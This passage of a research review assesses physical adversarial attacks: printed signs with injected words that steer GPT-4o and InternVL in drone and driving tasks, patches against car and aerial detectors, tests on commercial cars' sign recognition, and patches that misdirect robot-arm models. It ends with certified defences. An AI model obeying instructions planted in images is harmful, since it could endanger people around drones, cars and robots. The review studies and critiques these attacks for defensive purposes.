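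The signs were tested on three tasks. In the first, a simulated drone chooses which of two rooftops is safe to land on. In the second, a driving system called DriveLM answers questions about camera images and then picks an action. In the third, a drone system called CloudTrack looks for a car matching a description. The target models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5, both from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. On the images used to optimise the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer 72.75% of the time in the landing task and 81.78% of the time on DriveLM. The table shows the results on images not used in the optimisation.

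| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer without any sign, so its success rates overstate the signs' effect. On DriveLM, the signs raised the rate by only 18 points. Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a continuous flight in a simulator, where the drone's height, angle and light kept changing. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but it flew to the dangerous one in 92% of runs when that roof carried the words "Safe to land".

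The physical test used signs printed on paper and photographed with the camera of a small robot car. Another robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o told the car to proceed 87.76% of the time when the sign was on the other robot and 92.50% of the time when it was at the side of the route. The rates for InternVL were 54.29% and 42.14%. With no sign, the models made this mistake 4.28% and 17.40% of the time.

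The experiment compared the sign with an empty scene and did not test a sign with neutral words. As with the stop-sign stickers, this omission matters less because the attack was targeted. GPT-4o's explanations also suggest that the words had the effect. One explanation quoted "PROCEED ONWARD", mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, and then concluded that the sign suggested it was safe to do so.

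### Legible words and precise textures

Burbano and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the words from that of the colours. For the "colours only" version, they optimised the colours but took the words from an earlier method or at random from their list. For "words only", they used the phrases on their list in plain colours such as black and white. These are the success rates on GPT-4o, counting only attacks on DriveLM that aimed to make the car proceed:

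| Task | Colours only | Words only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| DriveLM | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |

The words mattered more than the colours in every task, but colours made a large difference to the landing attack. Part of that gain may come from leaving out weaker phrases, because the "words only" test seems to cover every phrase on the list, while the full attack in the last column uses only the best one.

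A written sign works only if the model can make out the letters. A capital E has three bars and two gaps, and each must be about two pixels high to be sure of filling a whole pixel. The letter therefore needs to be about ten pixels high, and a camera whose pixels each cover a centimetre of the sign could record letters 10 centimetres tall. Above that size, a slightly wrong red or a small tilt doesn't change the word. In the ballot test, by contrast, the scanner recorded the bubbles at full resolution, but most of the attacks still failed because the greys had changed.

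A word can also affect any model that reads it, unlike a texture, which depends on the network it was made for. Models that read better may even be easier to attack. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o followed signs on new images more often than InternVL because GPT-4o recognises text better, though the two models differ in many other ways. An image classifier with a fixed list of classes can't follow a written command.

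People can read the sign too, and may remove it. The researchers tried to make it less obvious to English speakers by writing it in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. In the example they show, each version made DriveLM turn left even though pedestrians were crossing. They don't report success rates by language.

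## How often do printed attacks succeed outside the laboratory?

A printed attack's success rate depends heavily on how researchers test it. There are four levels of evidence, and each adds conditions that the attacker can't fully control:

- **Pasted into an image:** software puts the pattern into an image file.
- **Printed and photographed:** a printer and camera change the pattern, and the viewpoint may vary.
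- **Moving scene:** the camera or the target moves, so distance, angle and light change during the test.
- **Complete commercial system:** the images go to a product whose software is secret and may combine many frames before it responds.

Researchers rarely test the same attack at all four levels, so most comparisons between levels also involve different models, targets or definitions of success.

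### A claim of strong transfer

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, a method for making patches that fool detectors the attacker can't access. AdvAD optimises one patch on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and adjusts the weight of each during training. It also blanks out random parts of the patch so that the attack doesn't depend on any one region.

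The researchers pasted the patches into photographs from the COCO collection and measured mean average precision (mAP), which is average precision averaged over all object classes. A lower score means a stronger attack. AdvPatch, an earlier method, was trained on YOLOv5 alone.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.1% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Grey | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
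| White | 53.8% | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| AdvPatch | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| AdvAD | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

AdvAD didn't train on SSD, so the SSD result tests whether its patch transfers to a new detector. The patch left SSD's mAP 20 points lower than a plain white patch did, so the pattern clearly transferred. It left mAP about five points lower than AdvPatch did. Zhu and colleagues also trained patches on the other two pairs of detectors and tested each on the detector left out. These patches left mAP 26 points lower than the white patch did on YOLOv5 and 12 points lower on Faster R-CNN.

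The physical evidence is much weaker. The researchers photographed printed images that contained the patch, then placed printed patches in indoor and outdoor scenes. They write that AdvAD "consistently achieves high attack success rates", but they show only example pictures and report no physical success rate, number of trials or printed control patch. The paper therefore supports transfer between detectors on image files, but does not establish how often the printed patches work.

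### One patch from many viewpoints

The photograph collection APRICOT contains real printed patches, but each picture records only one distance, angle and background. *AdvScene* fills in the missing views by reconstructing a real scene in three dimensions. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs and can draw it from new positions. The researchers attach a finished patch to an object in the reconstruction and map where it works.

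To check the reconstructions, they printed patches for seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They photographed each object from an average of about 305 positions and rendered the same views. They also tried the usual shortcut of warping a flat image of the patch and pasting it into the scene. They designed every patch to make a vision transformer predict a particular wrong class, and the attacker had full access to the model. The table shows how often the patches succeeded.

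| Distance | Angle from head-on | Real photographs | Flat overlay | *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
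| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

At close range and a steep angle, the flat overlay predicted success about 60% of the time, but the real patches almost never worked. Between 1 and 3 metres, though, the real patches did best at steep angles, above 45 degrees. This may be because the groups contain different mixtures of objects, so the table can't isolate the effect of angle.

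The researchers report 99.30% consistency between the reconstructions and the photographs. This figure is 100% minus the difference between the two overall success rates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The flat overlay scored 93.54% on the same measure, even though it was off by 60 percentage points in one group. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstructions overestimated success by about 15 to 17 percentage points. The researchers therefore rely mainly on their results for short and medium distances.

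They then used the method on 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, with 2,457 rendered views of each. Each patch succeeded most often near the view they had designed it for, and its success rate usually fell as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, the rate fell faster in some directions than others because a car passes a roadside sign on one side. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. Round and square patches did about equally well.

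Expectation over transformation made the largest difference. Without it, patches had almost no effect away from the original view. Training with random changes of perspective, rotation and scale produced nearly all of the benefit, while training only with blur, noise and compression left the success rate close to zero.

The non-printability score hardly changed the results, and the total variation penalty helped only a little. But these tests used rendered patches that were never printed, so they can't show whether penalising unprintable colours helps a real print.

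### Moving cars and cars seen from above

Printing a patch doesn't always lower its success rate. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) describes a test with two remote-controlled toy cars, one red and one white. The researchers put a printed patch on each bonnet and drove the cars towards a camera. The attack succeeded 95.9% of the time, slightly more often than on image files. A printed patch of random pixels in the same size and shape succeeded 3.7% of the time.

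This is strong evidence that the pattern mattered in that narrow setting. The researchers also tried the patch on the boot and door and in other shapes. They concluded that an attacker should use a patch under the same conditions as in training.

A test on full-size cars had more mixed results. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked a YOLOv3 detector they had full access to. They filmed three cars from a balcony about 40 metres above a street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. The patches were either a sheet of about 119 by 84 centimetres on the car's roof or a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car.

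They measured how much the patches reduced the detector's objectness score for each car. The last column shows the range across cars and conditions.

| Patch and place | Random patch, image files | Optimised patch, image files | Optimised patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, street | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Around the car, street | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Roof, car park | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

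In the street scene, strips around the car were the strongest attack when added digitally to images, but they were weaker than roof patches when printed. The printed roof patches there worked about as well as the digital ones. A roof patch moves with the car, but strips on the ground must line up with it, so small placement errors or changes of view could weaken the strips more. However, Du and colleagues tested printed strips on only two cars, both parked in sunlight.

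A lower objectness score doesn't necessarily hide a car. If the detection threshold is 0.5 and a car starts at 0.9, a 66% fall takes the score to 0.31 and hides the car, but a 25% fall takes it only to 0.68, so the detector still finds the car.

Du and colleagues didn't print a random patch as a control. This matters most for the white car in the car park, whose score fell by 25%. On image files from the same place, random patches had reduced scores by 51% on average. The physical result for that car is therefore no evidence that the optimised pattern did anything more than cover part of the roof.

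### The same aerial attack, measured differently

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also compare roof patches with patches around a car. Their table of physical results repeats values from Du and colleagues, whom they cite, so it isn't a second field test. They made their new measurements, of objectness and mAP, on image files. Without patches, the detector's mAP was 56.2%.

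| Patch | Fall in objectness, random | Fall in objectness, optimised | mAP, random | mAP, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 29.1% | 72.6% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Three strips around the car | 20.7% | 85.5% | 27.3% | 7.5% |
| Two strips beside the car | 15.7% | 67.4% | 39.7% | 10.9% |

Woo and Lee's conclusion that the optimised patterns caused most of the damage holds for objectness, but not for mAP in two of the designs. A random patch on the roof lowered mAP by 36 points, which is 72% of the 50-point drop caused by an optimised patch. Three random strips caused 59% of the drop in mAP that optimised strips did.

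Changing the measure also reverses another of their conclusions. Like Du and colleagues, they found that training patches with simulated rain, snow and fog made them worse at lowering objectness. But for all three designs, patches trained with simulated weather lowered mAP more than those trained without it, both on ordinary images and on images with simulated weather.

Their tests of the total variation penalty give some support for using smooth patterns. With no penalty, a set of three strips reduced objectness by 33%. The reduction was 81% with a moderate penalty and 47% with a very strong one, which made the pattern nearly uniform. Smoothing may have helped even on image files because cars are small in aerial images, so the patch loses fine detail when the software shrinks it to fit.

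Similar problems arise in measuring defences. Woo and Lee cite a benchmark presented at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025, in which Zheng and colleagues found that how accurately a defence locates a patch may not reliably indicate how well it protects the detector. Researchers also need to measure detection and attack success directly.

### Thirty attacks on four commercial cars

Many new cars have a camera that reads road signs and shows them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed attacks on four such cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from leading brands in the United States. The researchers call the cars C1 to C4 and don't say which result belongs to which model. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed-limit signs. C2 could read both.

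The researchers tried to hide the signs with three published attacks: a version of Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 made for detectors, and two labelled SIB and FTE in the study. The cars' software was secret, so they optimised each attack on two detectors they could access, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would transfer to the cars. That gave six stickered versions of each sign and 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty multistorey car park in sunny weather.

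An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that means before the car passes it. The cars displayed a new speed limit only as they passed the sign, where the limit takes effect.

All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Twenty-eight of the 30 attacks failed on all three drives. The other two succeeded on all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both hid the stop sign from C2. One used RP2 optimised on Faster R-CNN, and the other used SIB optimised on YOLOv5. The original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% on research models.

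The researchers had to recreate the attacks because the original code wasn't public. On the original models, the recreated attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%, so poor copies probably don't explain the failures.

Three drives give little information about any one combination. An attack that works on 63% of drives would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. The overall result is more reliable. The three drives for each combination always agreed, so each combination can be counted as one trial. Two successes in 30 are then consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 22%. This range assumes that the combinations are independent, although many share a car or an attack.

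The researchers also didn't test stickers with an arbitrary pattern, which would have shown whether covering part of the sign was enough to cause the two successes. But RP2 optimised on YOLOv5 failed on the same car and sign where RP2 optimised on Faster R-CNN worked, and the opposite happened with SIB. If the stickers covered similar parts of the sign, covering it can't be the whole explanation.

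Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. Cars from the same brand may use different cameras or software, so the estimate is probably too high.

### When a car remembers a sign

One possible reason for the failures is what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation, in which a car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. On every trial, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there.

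Memory makes it harder to hide a real sign, because one clear sighting is enough for the car to remember it. It also makes it easier to plant a false sign, which needs to fool the system only once. Suppose a car has 30 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches:

- An attack that hides the sign on 90% of them hides it throughout with a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.
- A false sign that the system detects on 10% of them appears at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

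Real frames are correlated, because each shows almost the same view as the one before. If the first frame determined the result for the whole approach, the probabilities would be 90% and 10%. With partial correlation, each probability should lie between that value and the one for independent frames.

Wang and colleagues extend the calculation to attacks whose success varies with distance. They divide the approach into n equal bands and estimate the chance of hiding a sign throughout as

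H = Π fᵢ^(d / (n·v·t))

and the chance that a false sign appears at least once as

A = 1 − Π (1 − aᵢ)^(d / (n·v·t))

- fᵢ is the share of frames in band i in which the real sign stays hidden.
- aᵢ is the share of frames in band i in which the model detects the false sign.
- d is the distance from which the model can normally detect the sign.
- v is the car's speed.
- t is the shortest sighting that the car will remember.
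- Π means multiplying the results for all the bands.

The car travels the distance d in d/v seconds, so it has d/(v·t) separate chances to store the sign in memory. With five chances and a success rate of 50% on each, H is 3% and A is 97%.

Wang and colleagues printed the RP2 attack and tested it outdoors on the model it was designed for. It hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, including nearly all frames from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of those from 5 to 10 metres. Averaged over several speeds and values of t, its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6%.

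That estimate depends heavily on t. The tests on the cars established only that one second is long enough. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 about a 15% chance of success if t is one second, but only 2% if it is half a second.

The next table compares the printed attacks on six research models they weren't designed for with the results on the cars.

| Attack | Transfer rate in original paper | Average over frames | Estimate with memory | Successful combinations on cars |
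|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

Wang and colleagues see the low estimates as evidence that memory is a major reason the attacks failed on the cars, but the estimates match the car results less closely than they seem to. C1 showed no indication of spatial memorisation, yet it resisted all six attacks, so something else must have protected it. C2 did memorise signs, but two of the six stop-sign attacks on it succeeded, a higher rate than the estimates suggest. All the other failed attacks involved speed-limit signs, which the six-model test didn't include.

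The low driving speed also helped the cars detect the signs. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. A system that stores the signs it detects therefore had about six times as long to detect one. The same stickers might hide a sign more often in normal traffic.

Wang and colleagues calculated how memory would affect false signs, but didn't test such signs on the cars. On the six research models, SIB's false stop sign had an estimated 64.2% chance of being detected at least once, while its hiding attack had a 12.4% chance of lasting the whole approach. If commercial systems store signs after very short sightings, false signs may be a more serious threat than hidden ones. A system would be harder to fool if it stored a sign only after several matching frames.

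### What the physical tests measured

The main physical tests differ so much that their success rates can't be put on one scale.

| Study | Size of physical test | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| *Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* | 2 toy cars | The detector gives the car another label |
| *AdvScene* | 7 objects, about 2,100 photographs | The classifier chooses the attacker's class |
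| Du and colleagues | 3 cars, 5,783 video frames with patches | The objectness score falls |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 cars, 90 drives with attacks | The car doesn't display the sign in time |
| Zhu and colleagues | Example pictures | No physical measure given |

The large numbers of frames and photographs come from very few objects. Du and colleagues' 5,783 frames show only three cars, so we can learn little from them about how the attack would work on a fourth. Wang and colleagues made far fewer observations, but of these tests, only theirs defined success as a finished product giving the driver the wrong information.

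Different definitions of success can also make similar outcomes look different. Shrestha and colleagues counted only missed vehicles as successes, and their printed roof decals never succeeded in 21 pairs of photographs. Du and colleagues would have recorded some effect if a car's score had fallen from 0.9 to 0.7, even though the detector still found the car.

### Demonstrations and malicious use

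In all of these tests, researchers made the attack, chose the site and knew which error to look for. Their results estimate how often an attack works when someone tries it, not how often anyone uses one to cause harm. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of all four cars, but that doesn't show that anyone has misused the weakness.

To confirm a malicious attack, investigators would need evidence that someone placed a pattern to deceive a model, and a recording or log showing that the pattern caused the car's error. A strange pattern near the scene of an error is not enough, because vandals deface road signs for other reasons and models also make mistakes on ordinary scenes, as stereo cameras do with evenly spaced fences.

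## Can a printed patch misdirect a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the orange". Researchers have used printed patches to make real robot arms fail simple tasks and, in about a third of trials, to make an arm pick up a knife instead of a carrot. But most of the evidence comes from simulators, where software pastes the patch into the camera image.

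### From an image to a movement

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a typical VLA model as having three parts:

- A visual encoder turns the camera image into a list of vectors, called embeddings, one for each small square of the image.
- A language encoder does the same for the words of the instruction.
- A large language model takes both lists and produces an action.

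OpenVLA, the open-source model that most of these studies attack, produces seven numbers at each step. Three move the robot's hand, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model runs again. A task can take several hundred steps.

A patch that stays in view appears in every camera image, so it can disturb every decision. Errors can also build up, because a wrong movement changes the next image. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of an error that the robot can't correct, the task will fail about 63% of the time.

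A camera fixed above a table is an easier target than a camera on a car because the patch keeps the same size and angle in the image throughout the task. But many robots have a second camera on the wrist, whose view changes as the arm moves.

### Failure with and without an optimised pattern

An attacker may want the robot to fail at its task or to do something specific. Failure is weaker evidence that the printed pattern worked, because robots often fail without interference and any patch, whatever is printed on it, can hide an object the robot needs to see.

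Most of the simulated tests use LIBERO, a benchmark with four groups of tasks for a robot arm. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, report that a patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate on LIBERO from 23.5% to 28.3%. Xu and colleagues used noise patches of the same size, about 5% of the image, and measured a rise from 25.3% to 46.7%. Placement may explain the difference, because Lu and colleagues chose positions that didn't cover the objects in the scene, while Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches might sometimes cover them. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used an ordinary picture instead of noise, and the failure rate rose from 23.5% to 39.5%.

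Optimised patches do far more damage. Taowen Wang's team published the first patch attacks on OpenVLA in 2024 and designed them to change the model's predicted actions directly. When Xu and colleagues repeated two of these attacks, each made about 97% of tasks fail.

### What the attacker needs to know

Those early attacks needed the parameters of the whole model. Xu and colleagues' attack, EDPA, needs only those of the two encoders. It optimises the patch to increase two quantities, the first of which measures how much the patch changes the match between image and words:

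(1 / NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ) |

- pᵢ is the embedding of image square i without the patch, and p′ᵢ is its embedding with the patch.
- wⱼ is the embedding of word j.
- N and M are the numbers of squares and words.
- cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

If a square's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the embedding of the word "bowl" and the patch lowers it to 0.1, that pair adds 0.2 to the sum. The second quantity grows as each square's embedding becomes less like the one it had without the patch. Neither quantity specifies a movement, so an attacker can use EDPA to make tasks fail but not to choose what the robot does instead.

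The table shows average failure rates on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA, while π0 has a different design and training data.

| Model | No patch | Random noise | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

The last two models also use a wrist camera, and the software pasted a separate patch into each camera's image. A single real sticker would look different in the two cameras' images and would move across the wrist camera's view.

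Attention maps of OpenVLA suggest how the attack works. Without a patch, the instruction's words directed attention to the robot arm and the objects. With the EDPA patch, attention in the first layer moved mostly to the patch, much as it did in the attacks on vision transformers. Random noise hardly changed the attention maps.

Lu and colleagues tried to fool models that the attacker has no access to at all. They optimised a patch on OpenVLA to push its image features as far as possible from their normal values, hoping that other models' features would move too. A linear map from OpenVLA's features explained about 65% of the variation in another model's. If such a map exists, then

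‖Δg‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖ − ε

where Δz is the shift in OpenVLA's features, Δg is the shift in the other model's, σ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction, and ε limits the part that the map misses. This guarantees nothing if σ is small. With σ = 0.1, ε = 2 and a shift of 10, the lower bound is −1. Lu and colleagues don't report σ or ε, so their tests are better evidence than the formula.

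In 400 simulated runs per condition, their patch cut the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 98.25% to 5.75%, compared with 41.25% under the best older attack. On π0, success fell only from 92% to 86%. Xu and colleagues' random noise had raised π0's failure rate by about five points, so covering part of the image could explain most of that fall. The patch therefore transferred strongly only between closely related models.

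The attack also includes one term that draws attention to the patch and another that makes the patch's meaning clash with the instruction. Removing either one changed the success rate by two percentage points or less, which could be due to chance. Removing the part that shifts the features raised the success rate from 61.5% to 85.75%.

Han and colleagues can make a patch using only the actions that the target model predicts. They alter an ordinary picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, so that the patch still looks natural. At each step, their method tries random variations and moves away from those that produce actions far from the attacker's target. The patches made OpenVLA fail 86% of tasks, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary picture and 42.3% for an older attack that the researchers adapted to work without gradients.

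Han and colleagues call their attack targeted, but these figures measure how often the robot failed its task. With no patch, their "attack success rate" is 23.5%, which is OpenVLA's usual failure rate.

### Seeing only the start of a task

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who sees only the first frames of a task and designs one patch for all the remaining frames. They call this a grey-box attack, although it uses the model's gradients and attention maps.

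The method puts the patch where the instruction draws the most attention in the last frame seen. It then optimises the patch to move attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the robot's hand in a direction that would bend its path sharply. When the attacker had 30 frames, OpenVLA failed an average of 81% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 55–59% for older attacks under the same limit. Removing the attention part lowered the failure rate to 64%, and removing the path part lowered it to 67%. With only ten frames, the full method's failure rate was 59%.

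These figures don't fit well with those in other papers. Wang and colleagues report that OpenVLA failed only 12% of the time in one group of long tasks under an older attack, while Xu and colleagues found that it failed 48% of such tasks with no patch. The two teams may have counted different runs or used different set-ups.

The attack is also too slow to use during the task the attacker is watching. In the simulator, the patch appears as soon as the observed frames end, but computing it took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. At LIBERO's 20 steps per second, even the longest tasks last only 26 seconds. A real attacker would have to watch the start of one run and place the patch before a later one.

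### Steering the robot to a chosen object

Some newer VLA models produce a plan before they act. GraspVLA draws a box around the target object, MolmoAct predicts a path, and InstructVLA writes a short subtask. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used these plans to make the robot carry out a task the attacker chose.

The first test measured how much the plan matters by pairing the instruction for one object with the plan for another. GraspVLA picked up the object in the plan 94.2% of the time and never picked up the one in the instruction. MolmoAct completed the planned task 13% of the time and the instructed one 16%, so neither the plan nor the instruction clearly had more influence.

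The attack is white-box and optimises a patch to make the model produce the attacker's plan, the attacker's actions, or both. The table shows how often the simulated robot completed the attacker's task.

| Patch | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Optimised for actions | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Optimised for the plan | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% |
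| Optimised for both | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% |

Random noise almost never produced the attacker's task, so covering part of the image can't explain these results. MolmoAct completed only 50.4% of its ordinary tasks in a larger set, which suggests that the attack's success rate on it was close to the highest possible. Changing the plan alone wasn't enough with InstructVLA, which wrote the attacker's subtask but often made repetitive movements that achieved nothing.

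The patches worked almost as well when the objects were in new positions, with an average success rate of 51.6% compared with 52.5%. They depended much more on the instruction. In one task, rewording the instruction cut the success rate on InstructVLA from 67.4% to 25.1%. When Huang and colleagues tried to make a single patch work for several instructions about objects in the scene, it succeeded 25% of the time on InstructVLA, 6% on GraspVLA and 0.7% on MolmoAct. Unlike Burbano and colleagues' signs, which steered a small robot car with readable words, these patches have no written message and must be optimised for a particular model. Even switching to another version of MolmoAct cut the success rate from 48% to 18%.

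### After the patch is gone

Removing a patch doesn't undo the movements it caused. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the lasting damage by pasting EDPA patches into the camera images of a simulated robot, removing them, and letting the robot continue with the same number of steps left.

The researchers removed the patch two seconds after it first clearly changed the robot's movements. OpenVLA-OFT then completed 36.2% of 69 long tasks, compared with 95.7% after a random patch of the same size and 100% when no patch had been used.

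Wu and colleagues also added random errors to the robot's movements, each as large as the error the patch had caused at the same stage. The robot then completed 89.9% of the tasks, or 87.0% when all the errors in a run pointed in the same direction. The size of the errors alone therefore didn't explain the difference, and the optimised patch must have pushed the robot in particularly harmful directions. This result also means that noticing a patch after two seconds would often be too late to save the task.

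### Printed patches and real arms

The real-robot tests are much smaller than the simulated ones. In Lu and colleagues' paper, the results labelled "physical" come from the LIBERO simulation benchmark, with patches optimised on recordings of real robots. They also tested the patch on a real robot, with three attempts at each of three tasks, and report that it made every attempt fail. They don't report how often the robot succeeded without the patch.

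Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues report more detailed results:

| Printed patch | Trials with patch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first task, 18 × 18 cm | 50 | Success fell from 72% to 12% |
| Wang and colleagues, second task, 18 × 18 cm | 50 | Success fell from 58% to 8% |
| Huang and colleagues, flat on the table, 20 × 20 cm | 15 | Picked up the knife 5 times |
| Huang and colleagues, tablecloth, 57 × 43 cm | 50 | Picked up the knife 19 times |
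| Huang and colleagues, natural-looking tablecloth, 57 × 43 cm | 50 | Picked up the knife 17 times |

Wang and colleagues ran another 50 trials of each task without a patch, but neither team reports testing an unoptimised print of the same size. The missing test matters more for Wang and colleagues because they measured only failure. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 27 percentage points in any group of tasks. The printed patch raised it by 60 and 50 points, so the pattern probably caused much of the increase, unless the real robot was far more sensitive to clutter. A rigid support also helped the attack by keeping the patch facing an overhead camera.

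In Huang and colleagues' tests, the robot was supposed to pick up a carrot, but with the patch present it often chose a knife instead. An ordinary print would be unlikely to cause this error so often, although they don't report how often the robot chose the knife with no patch. Two fixed cameras pointed at the table, so the patch had to work from both angles.

The patch on the table changed GraspVLA's plan at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot picked up the knife in only five. With so few trials, the true rate of picking up the knife could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. In some of the failed attacks, the arm's movement had changed the scene too much for the patch to work. In others, the model drew its box around the patch itself, perhaps because the patch had taken on the texture of the knife.

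The tablecloths worked even with objects standing on them. This is surprising because hiding the central 10% of a patch in simulation reduced the attack's success on GraspVLA to zero. The tablecloth had about six times the area of the smaller print, so more of the pattern may have stayed visible.

Both teams give the size of their prints in centimetres, not as a share of the image. An 18-centimetre square would fill 5% of the image, the share used in many of the simulations, if the camera saw a square area about 80 centimetres wide at the patch's distance. OpenVLA uses 224-by-224-pixel images, so each pixel would cover about 3.6 millimetres of the patch.

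The attacks don't seem to depend on fine detail. When Wang and colleagues blurred their simulated images, the average failure rate fell only from 81.0% to 80.2%. For their real-world patches, Huang and colleagues used a total variation penalty that cut a measure of fine detail by almost 99% compared with a weak penalty. The robot still picked up the knife in over a third of the tablecloth trials.

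## Does spatial structure help the defender too?

A sticker covering 2% of a photograph leaves the other 98% unchanged, while noise spread over the whole image leaves the defender no clean region to rely on. A defender can look for the patch and remove it, hide parts of the image until the patch is covered, or classify many small parts separately and take a vote so that the clean parts outnumber the rest. Voting limits how much one region can affect the result, like the cap on local evidence described earlier.

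Some of these defences are certified, which means they come with a proof that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the output. Defences without a proof often fail against new attacks. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, report that another team's attack cut the ImageNet accuracy of a leading uncertified defence from 71% to 14%. A certificate also covers future attacks that stay within its assumptions.

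### Outvoting the patch

Levine and Feizi certify images using column smoothing. This method keeps one vertical band of the image, s pixels wide, blanks out the rest and runs a classifier on what remains. It repeats this with the band starting at every column, wrapping round at the edge, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 predictions. Each prediction is one vote, and the class with the most votes becomes the final prediction.

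A patch can change only the votes of bands that overlap it. If the patch is m pixels wide and starts at column i, a band starting at column x overlaps it when

i − s + 1 ≤ x ≤ i + m − 1

At one end of this range, only the band's last column touches the patch, and at the other end, only its first column does. The range contains m + s − 1 whole numbers, so the patch touches at most that many bands, which is 50 when m = 32 and s = 19.

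At worst, the attacker turns 50 votes for the leading class into 50 votes for the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 100. A lead of more than 100 votes is therefore safe, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is. For example, if the true class has 130 votes and no other class has more than 25, the lead is at least 105 and the certificate holds. A lead of exactly 100 is also enough if ties go to the leading class.

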